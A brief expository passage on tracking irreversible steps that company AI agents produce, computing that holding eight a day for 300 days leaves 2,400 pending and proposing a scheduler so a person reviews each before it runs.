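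Someone has to keep track of held steps. If the company's agents produce eight irreversible steps a day and the company holds each for 300 days, 2,400 will be pending at any time, too many for anyone to remember. A scheduler can store them, along with the reason for each hold and its owner. Only eight come due each day, so a person has time to review each one before it runs.
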